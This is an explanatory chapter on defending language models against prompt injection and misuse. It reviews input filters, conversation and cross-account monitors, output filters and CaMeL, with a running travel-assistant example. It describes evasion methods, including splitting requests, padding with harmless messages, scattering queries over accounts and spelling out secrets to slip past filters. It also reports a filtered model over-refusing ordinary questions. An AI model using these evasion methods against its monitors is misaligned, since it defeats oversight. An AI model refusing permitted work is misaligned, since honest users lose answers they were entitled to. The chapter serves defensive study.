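To build an input filter, developers usually label a set of messages as harmless or malicious and train a small classifier to predict the label. The classifier scores each new message, and the filter flags the message if its score exceeds a threshold the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate (the share of attacks that the filter flags), but also raises the false positive rate.

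Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* describes a filter of this kind that anyone can download. It comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, both tiny compared with the models they protect. Meta trained them on ordinary web text and prompts, known injections and jailbreaks, injections it had generated, and attacks that testers had used on earlier versions. The classifier accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so an operator has to split longer text into segments. The travel assistant's tenth request, at 2,050 tokens, would need five segments, and the filter would classify each one independently of the others.

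The table gives Meta's results for English text. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless message.

| Version | AUC | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Time per 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 19.3 ms |

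The first version shows why AUC is a poor basis for choosing a filter. It ranked an attack above a harmless message almost every time, yet it missed nearly four-fifths of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. A small share of harmless messages must have had very high scores, so the threshold had to be set above the scores of most attacks. Meta credits the improvement to a training change that made the filter give its highest scores more reliably to text resembling known injections.

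These are Meta's own figures from a private test, although the test data came from different sources than the training data. Meta warns that attackers may develop ways around the filter, and Nasr and colleagues usually bypassed PromptGuard with an adaptive search.

### Conspicuous overrides and ordinary questions

Prompt Guard 2 is meant to flag any message that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or likely to succeed. Messages that order the travel assistant to ignore its rules are therefore the easiest attacks for it to catch. Its training data contains many similar messages, honest customers almost never write them, and each one contains all the evidence needed to flag it.

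A filter that applied Meta's definition perfectly would let through a customer's question about whether new employees find the staff code easy to remember, because the customer hasn't tried to override anything. The first version of Prompt Guard had a broader label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped that label because it was too broad to be useful.

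The company could retrain the filter to flag innocuous questions about staff discounts, but honest customers ask them too. Suppose these questions make up 3% of attackers' messages and 2% of honest customers' messages. A filter that flagged them all would catch 3% of attackers' messages at a false positive rate of 2%, which is hardly better than flagging messages at random. A larger classifier wouldn't help if both groups worded their questions the same way.

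### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose the travel company receives a million messages, of which 0.1% are attacks. Its filter has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. The filter catches 900 of the 1,000 attacks. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless messages, so only about one flag in 12 is correct. The table compares this filter with two better ones.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Attacks flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
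|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 97.5% | 1% | 975 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |

Catching more attacks barely changes the share of correct flags, because harmless messages outnumber attacks by about 1,000 to one. Reducing false positives raises that share far more. If an employee needed two minutes to review each flag, reviewing all of the first filter's flags would take 363 hours.

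False alarms also add up within a conversation. If each harmless message has a 1% chance of triggering the filter, the chance that a harmless ten-message conversation meets at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

To keep the share of conversations with a false alarm below 1%, the company would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% per message. This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, which they probably aren't. A customer whose job involves access codes may trigger the filter repeatedly, while most customers never do. False alarms would then affect fewer conversations than calculated, but they would be concentrated among the same few customers.

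How much false alarms matter depends on how the company responds to a flag. Blocking the customer is severe when 11 out of 12 flags are wrong, but declining to discuss staff discounts in the next reply does very little harm to an honest customer.

### Attackers stopped and honest users hindered

Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, proposed judging a defence by its effect on both attackers and honest users, and counting whole sessions instead of messages. Their attacker failure rate is the share of attackers who never succeed, however many messages they send. Their session completion rate is the share of honest sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. An operator can combine the two into one score,

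V = (1 − λ)Q + λR

where Q measures security, R measures usefulness to honest users, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much weight honest users get.

Suppose a strict filter stops 90% of attackers and lets 80% of honest sessions finish, while a mild one stops 70% and lets 98% finish. The strict filter scores slightly higher with λ = 0.5 (0.85 to 0.84), but the mild one scores higher with λ = 0.8 (0.92 to 0.82). To use the formula, the company has to choose λ itself, and so state how much it values security.

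The researchers work at Lakera, a security company that runs a public game called Gandalf. Players try to extract a password from an assistant's system prompt, as an outsider might try to extract the travel company's code. In October and November 2024, 15,448 people sent 279,675 prompts to three OpenAI models that have since been replaced. The game randomly assigned the model, the assistant's task, and the order of three defences: a check for forbidden text, a second model that judged each exchange, and a more detailed system prompt.

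The defences caught different attacks. When Pfister and colleagues resubmitted the players' last prompts to all three, only 14.5% of the attacks failed against every defence. The players who reached a level combining the defences had already beaten each one separately, but only 2.9% to 6.4% of them got the password there, depending on the assistant's task. Players also solved fewer levels on average when the assistant had a narrow task, which supports the travel company's decision to limit its assistant to holidays.

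A guardrail can also use a session's history by ending the session after a set number of flags. In a test with the combined defence and a limit of three flags, this rule stopped 75% of the attacks that none of the defences had caught individually. Attackers had often triggered the defences several times before they found wording that worked.

Such a rule can have little effect on honest customers. With a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors, a customer who sends ten messages has about a 0.01% chance of triggering at least three flags. An attacker who sends ten messages, each with a 30% chance of being flagged, has a 62% chance of triggering at least three.

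The harm to honest users is less certain than the benefit. Pfister and colleagues measured it with 60 borderline requests that they wrote themselves and randomly combined into sessions, so the result may not reflect the harm to real customers. Usefulness scores also varied greatly with the choice of harmless messages. The session completion rate doesn't capture all of the harm, because adding defensive instructions to the system prompt made replies shorter even when the model didn't refuse.

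### Adding up weak evidence

A rule that counts flags ignores every message that falls just short of the threshold. A monitor can use these messages too if it knows how much evidence each one provides. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio L, which is how many times likelier a message is to come from an attacker than from an honest customer. If the messages are independent apart from who sent them, the odds of an attack after ten messages are

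odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × … × L₁₀

Suppose each question about the discount code has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. One question raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to only 0.15%, so no sensible threshold would flag it. Ten questions multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A flag from the filter with 90% detection and 1% false positives has a likelihood ratio of 90, so 11 of these questions provide about as much evidence as one flag.

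If 0.1% of conversations are attacks, a 58-fold increase in the odds raises the probability that this one is an attack to about 5.5%, which is still not enough to accuse anyone. After 20 such questions, the probability would be about 77%. The company could reasonably have the assistant stop discussing the code after the first ten questions and wait for more evidence before suspending an account.

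The calculation overstates the evidence if the questions share an innocent cause. A new employee who can't remember the code might ask ten questions about it for that reason alone. After the first question, the others add little evidence, so multiplying all ten ratios counts much of the same evidence several times.

Attackers can also try to dilute the evidence with harmless messages. If the monitor assigns a likelihood ratio of 0.9 to each ordinary question about hotels, 20 of them reduce the combined ratio from 58 to 7. But if attackers ask about hotels as often as other users do, those questions are not evidence of honesty, and the monitor should ignore them.

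Comparing a running total of evidence with a limit is called sequential hypothesis testing. More elaborate versions may add little if the underlying scores are good. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues tested a monitor that raises an alarm when a score from an outside model crosses a calibrated threshold. On mathematical reasoning and red-teaming data, it was competitive with monitors based on sequential hypothesis testing. Those experiments concerned unsafe output, so they don't show what works best against split requests.

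### Monitors that read the whole conversation

Nobody knows the true likelihood ratio of a question about birth years, so researchers usually ask a language model how suspicious the conversation looks. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared several ways of doing this. It built on *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen et al., 2025), which split harmful agent tasks into harmless-looking steps and found that mixing in unrelated harmless steps made the harmful tasks harder to recognise.

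Pramod and colleagues had a language model turn 582 of these harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones into full conversations with simulated tools. They also wrote endings for 947 pairs of a user task and an injection from AgentDojo, in which the agent either followed or ignored the injected instruction. The next table shows the results with Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, as the monitor. Detection rates are measured with false alarms on at most 10% of harmless conversations. An alarm is well timed if it comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal.

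| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split requests detected | Split requests with a well-timed alarm | Successful injections detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latest reply | The agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% |
| The whole conversation | The purpose of all the tasks together | 95.6% | 16.6% | No usable threshold |
| The whole conversation | The agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% |
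| Passages that another step has picked out | The agent's conduct in those passages | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% |

Reading the conversation history raised detection of split attacks from 78% to between 93% and 96%. But a 10% false positive rate is very high for ordinary traffic. If 1,000 of a million conversations were attacks, the second monitor would catch 956 of them and flag up to 99,900 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in 100 might be correct.

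The same monitor's failure on injections is less alarming than it looks. The harmless conversations in that part of the test also contained an injection, and counted as harmless because the agent ignored it. A monitor that reacts to hostile text will flag both kinds. A company that wants to know which web pages contain injections might welcome those flags, whereas one that wants to know whether its agent did any damage needs a monitor that judges actions. (Such a monitor reads the agent's replies, so it is partly an output filter.)

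Most of the badly timed alarms were early. The researchers count early alarms as failures because the monitor often reacted to harmless preparatory steps. This seems strict for an attack on a secret, where the company would want an alarm before the last digit leaks. Their concern is more persuasive when the model was going to refuse anyway. In conversations where the model refused at the point when it would otherwise have done something harmful, monitors that judged the agent's actions still raised an alarm 28% to 48% of the time on most of the models tested.

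One model wrote all the conversations, and other language models labelled the point at which harm began, so real attacks could look different. The attackers also didn't adapt to the monitor.

*An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes G-Guard, an earlier system that represents the conversation as a graph instead of giving a language model the full text. G-Guard extracts the people, things and ideas in each user message and links them to a node for that message. It then merges this graph with the graph of earlier messages, so a vague follow-up question stays connected to a harmful topic from several turns before. It also finds the most similar question in a labelled database and adds it to the graph as a hint. A graph neural network, which passes information along the links, then classifies the latest message.

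G-Guard correctly classified 96% of messages in conversations that ChatGPT had helped to generate. In conversations based on JailbreakBench, a public collection of requests, it correctly classified 76% of messages and caught 79% of the harmful ones. Two existing filters, Llama Guard and WildGuard, caught at most 2% of the harmful messages in any test when they read the users' messages.

G-Guard's JailbreakBench result is much weaker than the comparison suggests. About half of the messages were harmful, and 75% of G-Guard's flags were correct, which implies a false positive rate of about 26%. The harmless questions may have been unusually hard to distinguish from harmful ones, but no travel company could use a filter that flagged a quarter of its ordinary messages. G-Guard also scored perfectly on a third collection, HarmBench, but every system's accuracy there equalled its detection rate,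 so the test probably contained no harmless messages.

All the attack conversations came from one method, ActorAttack. Huang and colleagues drew their database of hints from the same collections as the test questions, so it may have contained close matches to them. Without the hints, G-Guard's accuracy on JailbreakBench was 53%, barely better than chance. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that G-Guard's performance against new kinds of attack is uncertain.

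### Keeping a record of each user

An attacker who starts a new session for each question defeats any monitor that reads one conversation at a time. The obvious defense is to keep a record for each user. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested this with dangerous biology questions that safety-trained models refuse and weaker models can't answer. In their attacks, a weak model without restrictions split each question into innocuous ones, sent them to a stronger model, and combined the answers. GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the 50 questions when asked directly. The best of four jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%.

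Split questions were also harder to detect than jailbreaks. Llama Guard 3, applied to one message at a time, had an AUC of 0.71 for the jailbreaks and 0.60 for the split questions (0.5 is chance). After the researchers retrained it on a sample of the same attacks, its AUC rose to 0.89 and 0.76. The harmless messages in this test were also parts of biology questions, but ones that models normally answer, so they were harder to tell from attacks than most everyday messages would be.

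A monitor that read each user's most recent messages, up to about 100, worked well if the attacker sent mostly harmful ones. It failed when the attacker added many harmless questions, because they pushed earlier evidence out of the set of messages it read. Brown and colleagues therefore had the monitor keep each user's 30 most suspicious messages, however old they were, and judge them together. This raised the AUC for split questions from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the retrained Llama Guard. Llama 3 70B, the stronger model, was evidently better at relating the messages to one another.

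Padding still raised the false positive rate considerably. One reason may be that long histories make harmless users look more suspicious. With a 1% false positive rate per message, a harmless user who sends 400 messages will trigger about four false alarms, and a list of that user's 30 most suspicious messages will include all of them.

### Evidence spread across accounts

A record for each user fails if the attacker opens several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a later study led by the same researcher, Davis Brown, describes a method meant to connect such accounts. Brown's team first built an attack in which one agent divided a hacking task among others that worked from separate accounts and didn't know the goal. At modest false positive rates, an ordinary monitor caught this attack about a fifth as often as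 it caught attacks within a single conversation.

Their defence works in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. Software converts the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places it in a cluster with similar requests from any account.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious requests.
4. If a new request looks suspicious on its own, or its cluster has accumulated enough evidence from other sessions, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

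The researchers hid attacks on 50 tasks among ordinary coding and web conversations. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, their monitor detected 81.1% to 87.2% of the attacks at false positive rates of 2.35% to 3.09%, while the ordinary monitor detected 75.0% at a false positive rate of 2.72%. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, their monitor detected 65.8% and the ordinary monitor 55%, both at a false positive rate of 1.47%.

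This is a moderate improvement. At the larger scale, a stream with 272 harmful conversations had 27,200 harmless ones, so a rate of 1.47% means the monitor refused something in about 400 harmless conversations. Attacks made up about 1% of that traffic, ten times the share in the travel company example, and detection would probably fall further if they were rarer. An attack counted as detected if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, even if earlier ones had already succeeded.

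Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that renaming files or changing the vocabulary could scatter related requests over several clusters and delay detection. The researchers responded by comparing each request with several nearby clusters instead of one. The monitor also unexpectedly caught repeated ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same message across accounts. Brown and colleagues write that an attacker who works hard to disguise the tasks can still partly succeed.

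For the travel company, it may be enough to require customers to log in with a verified booking before the assistant will discuss discounts, a simpler defence that makes opening 20 accounts expensive. The operator of a general chatbot that anyone can use with an email address can't do this without requiring people to identify themselves.

### Other providers, privacy and cost

A monitor covers only its own company's traffic. In the tests with biology questions, the attacker split the task and combined the answers on a separate model, and could have sent some of the questions to a second provider. To detect this, providers would have to share messages or summaries of them, which many users would object to. This matters most for dangerous knowledge, because several companies' models may have it. Nobody can learn the travel company's discount code from another provider's assistant, so the company's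 own monitor can check all the relevant questions, even if it can't always identify who asked them.

Monitoring across sessions also requires keeping and rereading people's messages. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and treat its false alarms as an ethical issue because they can send an innocent person's conversation to a human reviewer. A monitor that works across accounts extends this surveillance by storing one customer's messages to help judge another's.

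The company can reduce the intrusion by storing less. It could multiply the likelihood ratios as messages arrive, keep one running number for each account, and delete the text. But it could not then reread the messages when a customer disputes a flag, or notice that ten suspicious questions had the same innocent cause. If it instead keeps the records for a limited time, a patient attacker can wait until they expire. But if the company changes the discount code every month, it can safely delete the old records at the same time.

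Reading whole conversations also takes a lot of computation. The travel assistant's customers typically send messages of 40 tokens and receive replies of 150. In a ten-turn conversation, an input filter that reads only the customer's messages processes 400 tokens. A monitor that rereads the conversation at every new message processes 8,950, or 22 times as many, and usually needs a much larger model. Computation falls sharply if a small filter reads everything and the larger monitor reads only what looks suspicious. The cross-account monitor works this way, and Brown and colleagues report that it added negligible delay for about 99% of requests.

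## Output filters and limits on what the system may do

Input filters and conversation monitors have to detect attacks, and attackers can change what an attack looks like. An output filter, which checks replies before the system releases them, only has to detect the information it protects. The travel company knows which four digits should never appear in a reply. The company can also limit what the assistant can do, so that a successful attack achieves little.

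### Five controls for one discount code

Output controls differ in how much they depend on judgement. Comparing text with a known secret requires none, while asking a second model to assess a reply depends on it entirely. Fixed replies and limits in code depend less on judgement than a second model's review does, because they restrict what the system can do.

| Control | One message demanding the code | A series of questions about the code |
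|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Stops the four digits, but not the same number in words | Lets the answers through |
| Pattern matching | Stops more ways of writing the code, and also years and prices | Lets the answers through |
| A second model reads the reply | Stops many disguises, with some errors | Can stop hints if it also reads the questions |
| A fixed set of replies | The code cannot appear | Leaks only through the choice of reply |
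| Limits in code on actions | An outsider who gets the code cannot use it | The same |

Suppose the code is 4071. If the assistant obeys a demand for it, an exact-match filter finds the four digits and blocks the reply. The filter misses "four thousand and seventy-one" and an answer about birth years, because neither contains that string. It can also help an attacker. If a customer gets the assistant to write out lists of 100 numbers, the filter blocks only the list containing 4071, so the customer needs at most 99 lists to learn which hundred the code is in. Finding the code within that hundred takes seven more requests.

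A pattern filter could block any reply containing a four-digit number, including numbers written as words or with spaces between the digits. A blocked reply would reveal nothing about the code, because the filter treats all four-digit numbers alike. But a travel assistant constantly needs to write years, flight numbers and prices. If the company exempts prices, an attacker can ask for the code written as a price.

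A second model can detect the code in French or in a riddle, and the company can instruct it to block hints as well. It will block some harmless replies and let through some that reveal the code, and an attacker may be able to get the main model to write a reply that the second model misclassifies. It will miss many hints if it reads only the reply, since "No, it isn't" reveals nothing without the question. If it reads one exchange at a time, it can't detect how much the answers reveal together.

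When a model can only choose from a fixed set of replies, an attacker who persuades it can only make it choose the wrong one. This limits the leakage. With eight prepared texts, for example, each reply leaks at most three bits. But the system still has to decide which messages get a prepared reply. If a question about the secret code's digits goes to a model that writes freely, the limit doesn't apply.

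Limits written into the program restrict the system's actions. If the checkout gives the staff discount only to someone who has logged in as staff, an outsider can't use a discount code extracted from the assistant, whether the extraction took one message or 20. But an attacker can get around a badly designed limit by splitting one request into several. An assistant limited to £50 per refund can still refund £500 to a customer who asks ten times, unless the program also limits the total for each booking.

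### A competition to protect six characters

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that tested several of these controls together. The team organised it for SaTML, a conference on machine learning security. The models were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, which are now long out of date, so the success rates are of historical interest only, but the ways the filters failed are still instructive.

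Teams first built defences to stop a model from revealing a random six-character string in its system prompt. A defence could combine an addition to the system prompt, a Python program that altered the reply, and instructions for a second model that also altered the reply. Each part was limited to 512 characters. The organisers rejected defences that made the model much worse at ordinary questions, and accepted 44 of the 72 submitted.

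Teams then attacked one another's defences. They could practise without limit against each defence, with different random strings as the secrets. In the scored round, a team lost points for every new chat and had ten guesses at each secret. Of 137,063 chats, 5,461 (4%) ended with a correct guess. Thirty-five teams extracted at least one secret, and every defence failed at least once.

All three winning defences put fake secrets in the system prompt as decoys and used a Python filter to remove the real secret and simple variants of it. Two also changed the capitalisation of each reply, so a secret that got through would have lost its original capitals. One team's filter put the whole reply in capitals, and the second model then restored normal capitalisation. The other team's filter randomised the capitals for GPT-3.5 and had the second model correct them, but for Llama 2 the filter left the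 reply in lower case. If all six characters of the secret are letters, they have 64 possible capitalisations, far more than ten guesses can cover.

The attackers adapted to all of these defenses. They extracted the decoys one by one and told the model to ignore them. They also had the model describe each character and its case in words. These descriptions still gave the correct case after the capitals were changed, and they didn't match the filter's list of variants.

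Some filters leaked information about the secret. Some defences responded differently when a reply contained the real secret, so teams could confirm a possible answer without using one of their ten guesses. Others replaced the secret's characters wherever they appeared, so attackers asked simple questions with known answers and noted which characters were missing.

Six of the seven best defences ran on Llama 2, although GPT-3.5 was better at following instructions. One winning team suggested that GPT-3.5 was harder to manipulate, but that a successful attacker could get it to follow complicated instructions for disguising the secret. Llama 2 usually gave only slight variations of the secret, which a filter could catch. A more capable model can therefore make an output filter less effective.

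Debenedetti and colleagues also published the number of messages that attackers sent in each chat, so readers can calculate how often attacks succeeded at each chat length.

| Attacker's messages | Share of successful chats | Share of unsuccessful chats | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.8% | 82.5% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 9.3% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 9.0% |
| 4–7 | 12.6% | 4.1% | 11.3% |
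| More than 7 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 5.5% |

Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that multi-turn conversations matter for successful attacks, and the winning attackers agreed that opening with harmless questions helped. The table alone doesn't establish this. If each message independently had a 3.3% chance of success, four messages would succeed at least once 12.6% of the time, slightly more often than chats of four to seven messages did. But teams may have used longer chats against harder defences, which would hide a real advantage of multi-turn attacks. Many of the one-message successes probably also depended on what a team had learned in earlier chats.

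The organisers mainly conclude that filtering is likely to fail even when the defender knows exactly which short string to protect, because the attacker can keep trying until something gets through. They expect filtering a vague category such as misinformation to be even harder. Their argument is persuasive for short filters around a model that knows the secret, but the rules forbade the best defence, which is to keep the secret from the model. A real company can also write longer filters and ban persistent attackers.

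In later tests, few of the Gandalf players who faced combined defences got the password. But in 2025 Nasr and colleagues beat every filter they attacked, and in 2026 Serpa and colleagues extracted a secret from most of the models they could test.

### From written rules to a filter

Dangerous knowledge has no fixed string for a program to match, so a filter for it has to use a model's judgement. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built such a filter for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An input classifier read the user's message, and an output classifier read the reply.

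The researchers began with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that specifies what the filter should allow and block. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for instance, while explaining how to acquire restricted chemicals isn't. (It is separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave.) They then turned the rules into training data:

1. A model without training in refusing harmful requests wrote requests in every category, along with harmless and harmful replies.
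2. Other programs produced variants of this text, for example by translating it, paraphrasing it or rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model that had descriptions of known jailbreaks generated new attacks, including multi-turn ones.
4. The researchers added a pool of harmless messages and trained the classifiers on the whole collection.

If a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples, without waiting to collect real attacks.

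The output classifier scores a reply while the main model is still writing it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If sₜ is its estimate after token t, the system stops the reply as soon as

max(s₁, …, sₜ) > θ

where θ is a threshold that the developer chooses. The maximum matters because the system can't resume a reply after stopping it, so one high score is enough. The researchers trained the classifier to predict the label of the whole reply from every unfinished version of it, and gradually shifted from using the latest score to using the highest one so far.

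If a classifier scores a reply as it is being written, users don't have to wait for a check at the end, but they see everything written before the reply is stopped. The method also has to be implemented correctly. In one test, a fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

### Testing the first version

Sharma and colleagues tested mainly for universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that get detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. They argue that a novice attempting a long technical process needs reliable answers at every step and can't tell when one is wrong.

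Researchers offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. When the researchers required detail similar to the unguarded model's, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all their reports.

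The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for any company to use it in a product. An improved version covering only chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. In automated tests, it cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%. The many hours of human testing were done on the prototype, while the low refusal rate comes from the improved version. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider set of weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

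Another test measured how much each part contributed. On a sample of messages from the contest, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The attackers hadn't tailored these messages to each combination of defences, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

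Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the same work, reports on a public demonstration the following month in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days. Four participants then got all eight answers, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The most effective methods included encodings, role-play, and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones. Anthropic points out that participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week, so participants could keep refining their attacks.

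Willison was disappointed that the first contest looked only for a universal jailbreak, since a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would also have revealed a serious gap. The results support him, because even for the hardest of the ten questions, four reports contained an answer at least half as detailed as the unguarded model's. People who pooled their reports could therefore have had such an answer to every question, although no single method provided them all.

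Sharma and colleagues reply that many high-scoring answers contained less useful information than their scores implied. Participants had reworded questions until the questions were nearly harmless, or produced very long replies that happened to include points the grader checked for. The researchers also argue that partial success is much less useful in a process with many steps. If each of ten steps independently had a 60% chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6%. The researchers describe this model as illustrative, and the result is less reassuring if an attacker can retry a failed step with another method.

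### Reading the question and the reply together

An output classifier that reads only the reply lacks context, like a checker that sees "No, it isn't" without the question about the discount code. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited such gaps. In one, the attacker split a forbidden request within a single message, scattering the pieces through a long harmless text, and had the model reassemble them. In the other, the model replaced dangerous terms with innocent ones, so its reply looked harmless to anyone who hadn't read the request.

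Such disguises can make the model's answers worse. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with another. This difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier". It checks the user's message first, then keeps checking the reply in the context of the conversation as the model writes it. In the travel company's case, such a classifier with suitable rules could recognise that "No, it isn't" rules out every birth year. It can also detect build-up in the current conversation. An attacker who asks each question in a new conversation still gets past the classifier, because it has no record of the other conversations.

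The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair, so the researchers divided the work into two stages. A classifier that needs little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. Since the first stage doesn't refuse anything, it can flag many harmless exchanges without annoying users.

The final version uses a linear probe as its first stage. A probe is a simple formula that takes a weighted sum of the numbers the main model has already computed while reading and writing. It therefore costs almost nothing to run. The researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens in training, so that one unusual word wouldn't trigger an alarm. When the probe finds an exchange suspicious, a separate classifier reads it too, and the system combines the two scores:

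z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

The two tend to make different mistakes, and in tests they did better together than either did alone. During a month of traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe forwarded about 5.5% of exchanges.

The next table compares the versions. A vulnerability here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

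| Version | Computing cost relative to the old pair | Vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the lower cost. According to Anthropic, the final version would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The new design reduced refusals by less than it seems. Anthropic contrasts the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from its first paper, but the old pair refused only 0.073% in this comparison.

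The evidence for greater robustness is encouraging but limited. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version and found no universal jailbreak. It had one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old pair, but a difference this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The three newer versions together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance would produce that difference from the old pair less than 5% of the time. Reading the question and the reply together therefore probably helps, but the results don't show that the final version is the most robust of the three.

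### Later breaches and refusals

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that an automated method also produced universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5 in February 2026. The institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

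Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with filters to block dangerous hacking requests, among others. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that in June 2026 Amazon got past the safeguards by presenting a security exercise as ordinary programming work. The US government then restricted exports of the model, and it was unavailable for three weeks. Techzine considered the bypass minor because less capable models could find the same security holes.

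Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic already knew about this attack when it trained the classifier, so the figure is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

A cautious filter threshold can also hinder honest users, as it did on Fable 5. When the reporter for Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* asked what protein is, the filter transferred the question to a weaker model, though the question got a normal answer soon afterwards. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker model.

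When the system switches to a weaker model instead of refusing, a false alarm does less harm because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic also notifies the user of the switch, which is fairer to honest users than secretly giving them worse answers, as the company had first planned for some requests about AI development. But an attacker can also use the notice to learn which messages the classifier has flagged.

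Some of these errors are hard to avoid. Anthropic explains that scientists researching a treatment sometimes have to produce the dangerous compounds that cause the disease. Their request may look much like a malicious one, and the wording alone may not show who is asking or why.

### How CaMeL separates plans from data

Constitutional Classifiers depend on a model recognising dangerous text. CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which Debenedetti and others published in March 2025, is designed so that an agent can read hostile text without that text determining its actions. It builds on a pattern Willison had proposed, in which one model plans and acts while another reads untrusted text.

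Suppose a customer asks the travel assistant to find the check-in time on her hotel's web page and email it to her sister with her booking. CaMeL would handle the request in five steps:

1. A privileged model reads the customer's request, but not the hotel's page, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The plan opens the booking, fetches the page, extracts the time, looks up the sister's address and sends the email.
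2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the hotel's page and returns the check-in time. The interpreter stores the answer as a value in the program.
4. The interpreter attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python examines the tool, the values and their labels, and either allows or denies the call.

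Suppose the hotel has hidden an instruction on its page to send the customer's bookings to an outside address. The instruction may influence the quarantined model, but that model can't send anything, and the plan contains no such step. The hidden text can change only the value the quarantined model returns.

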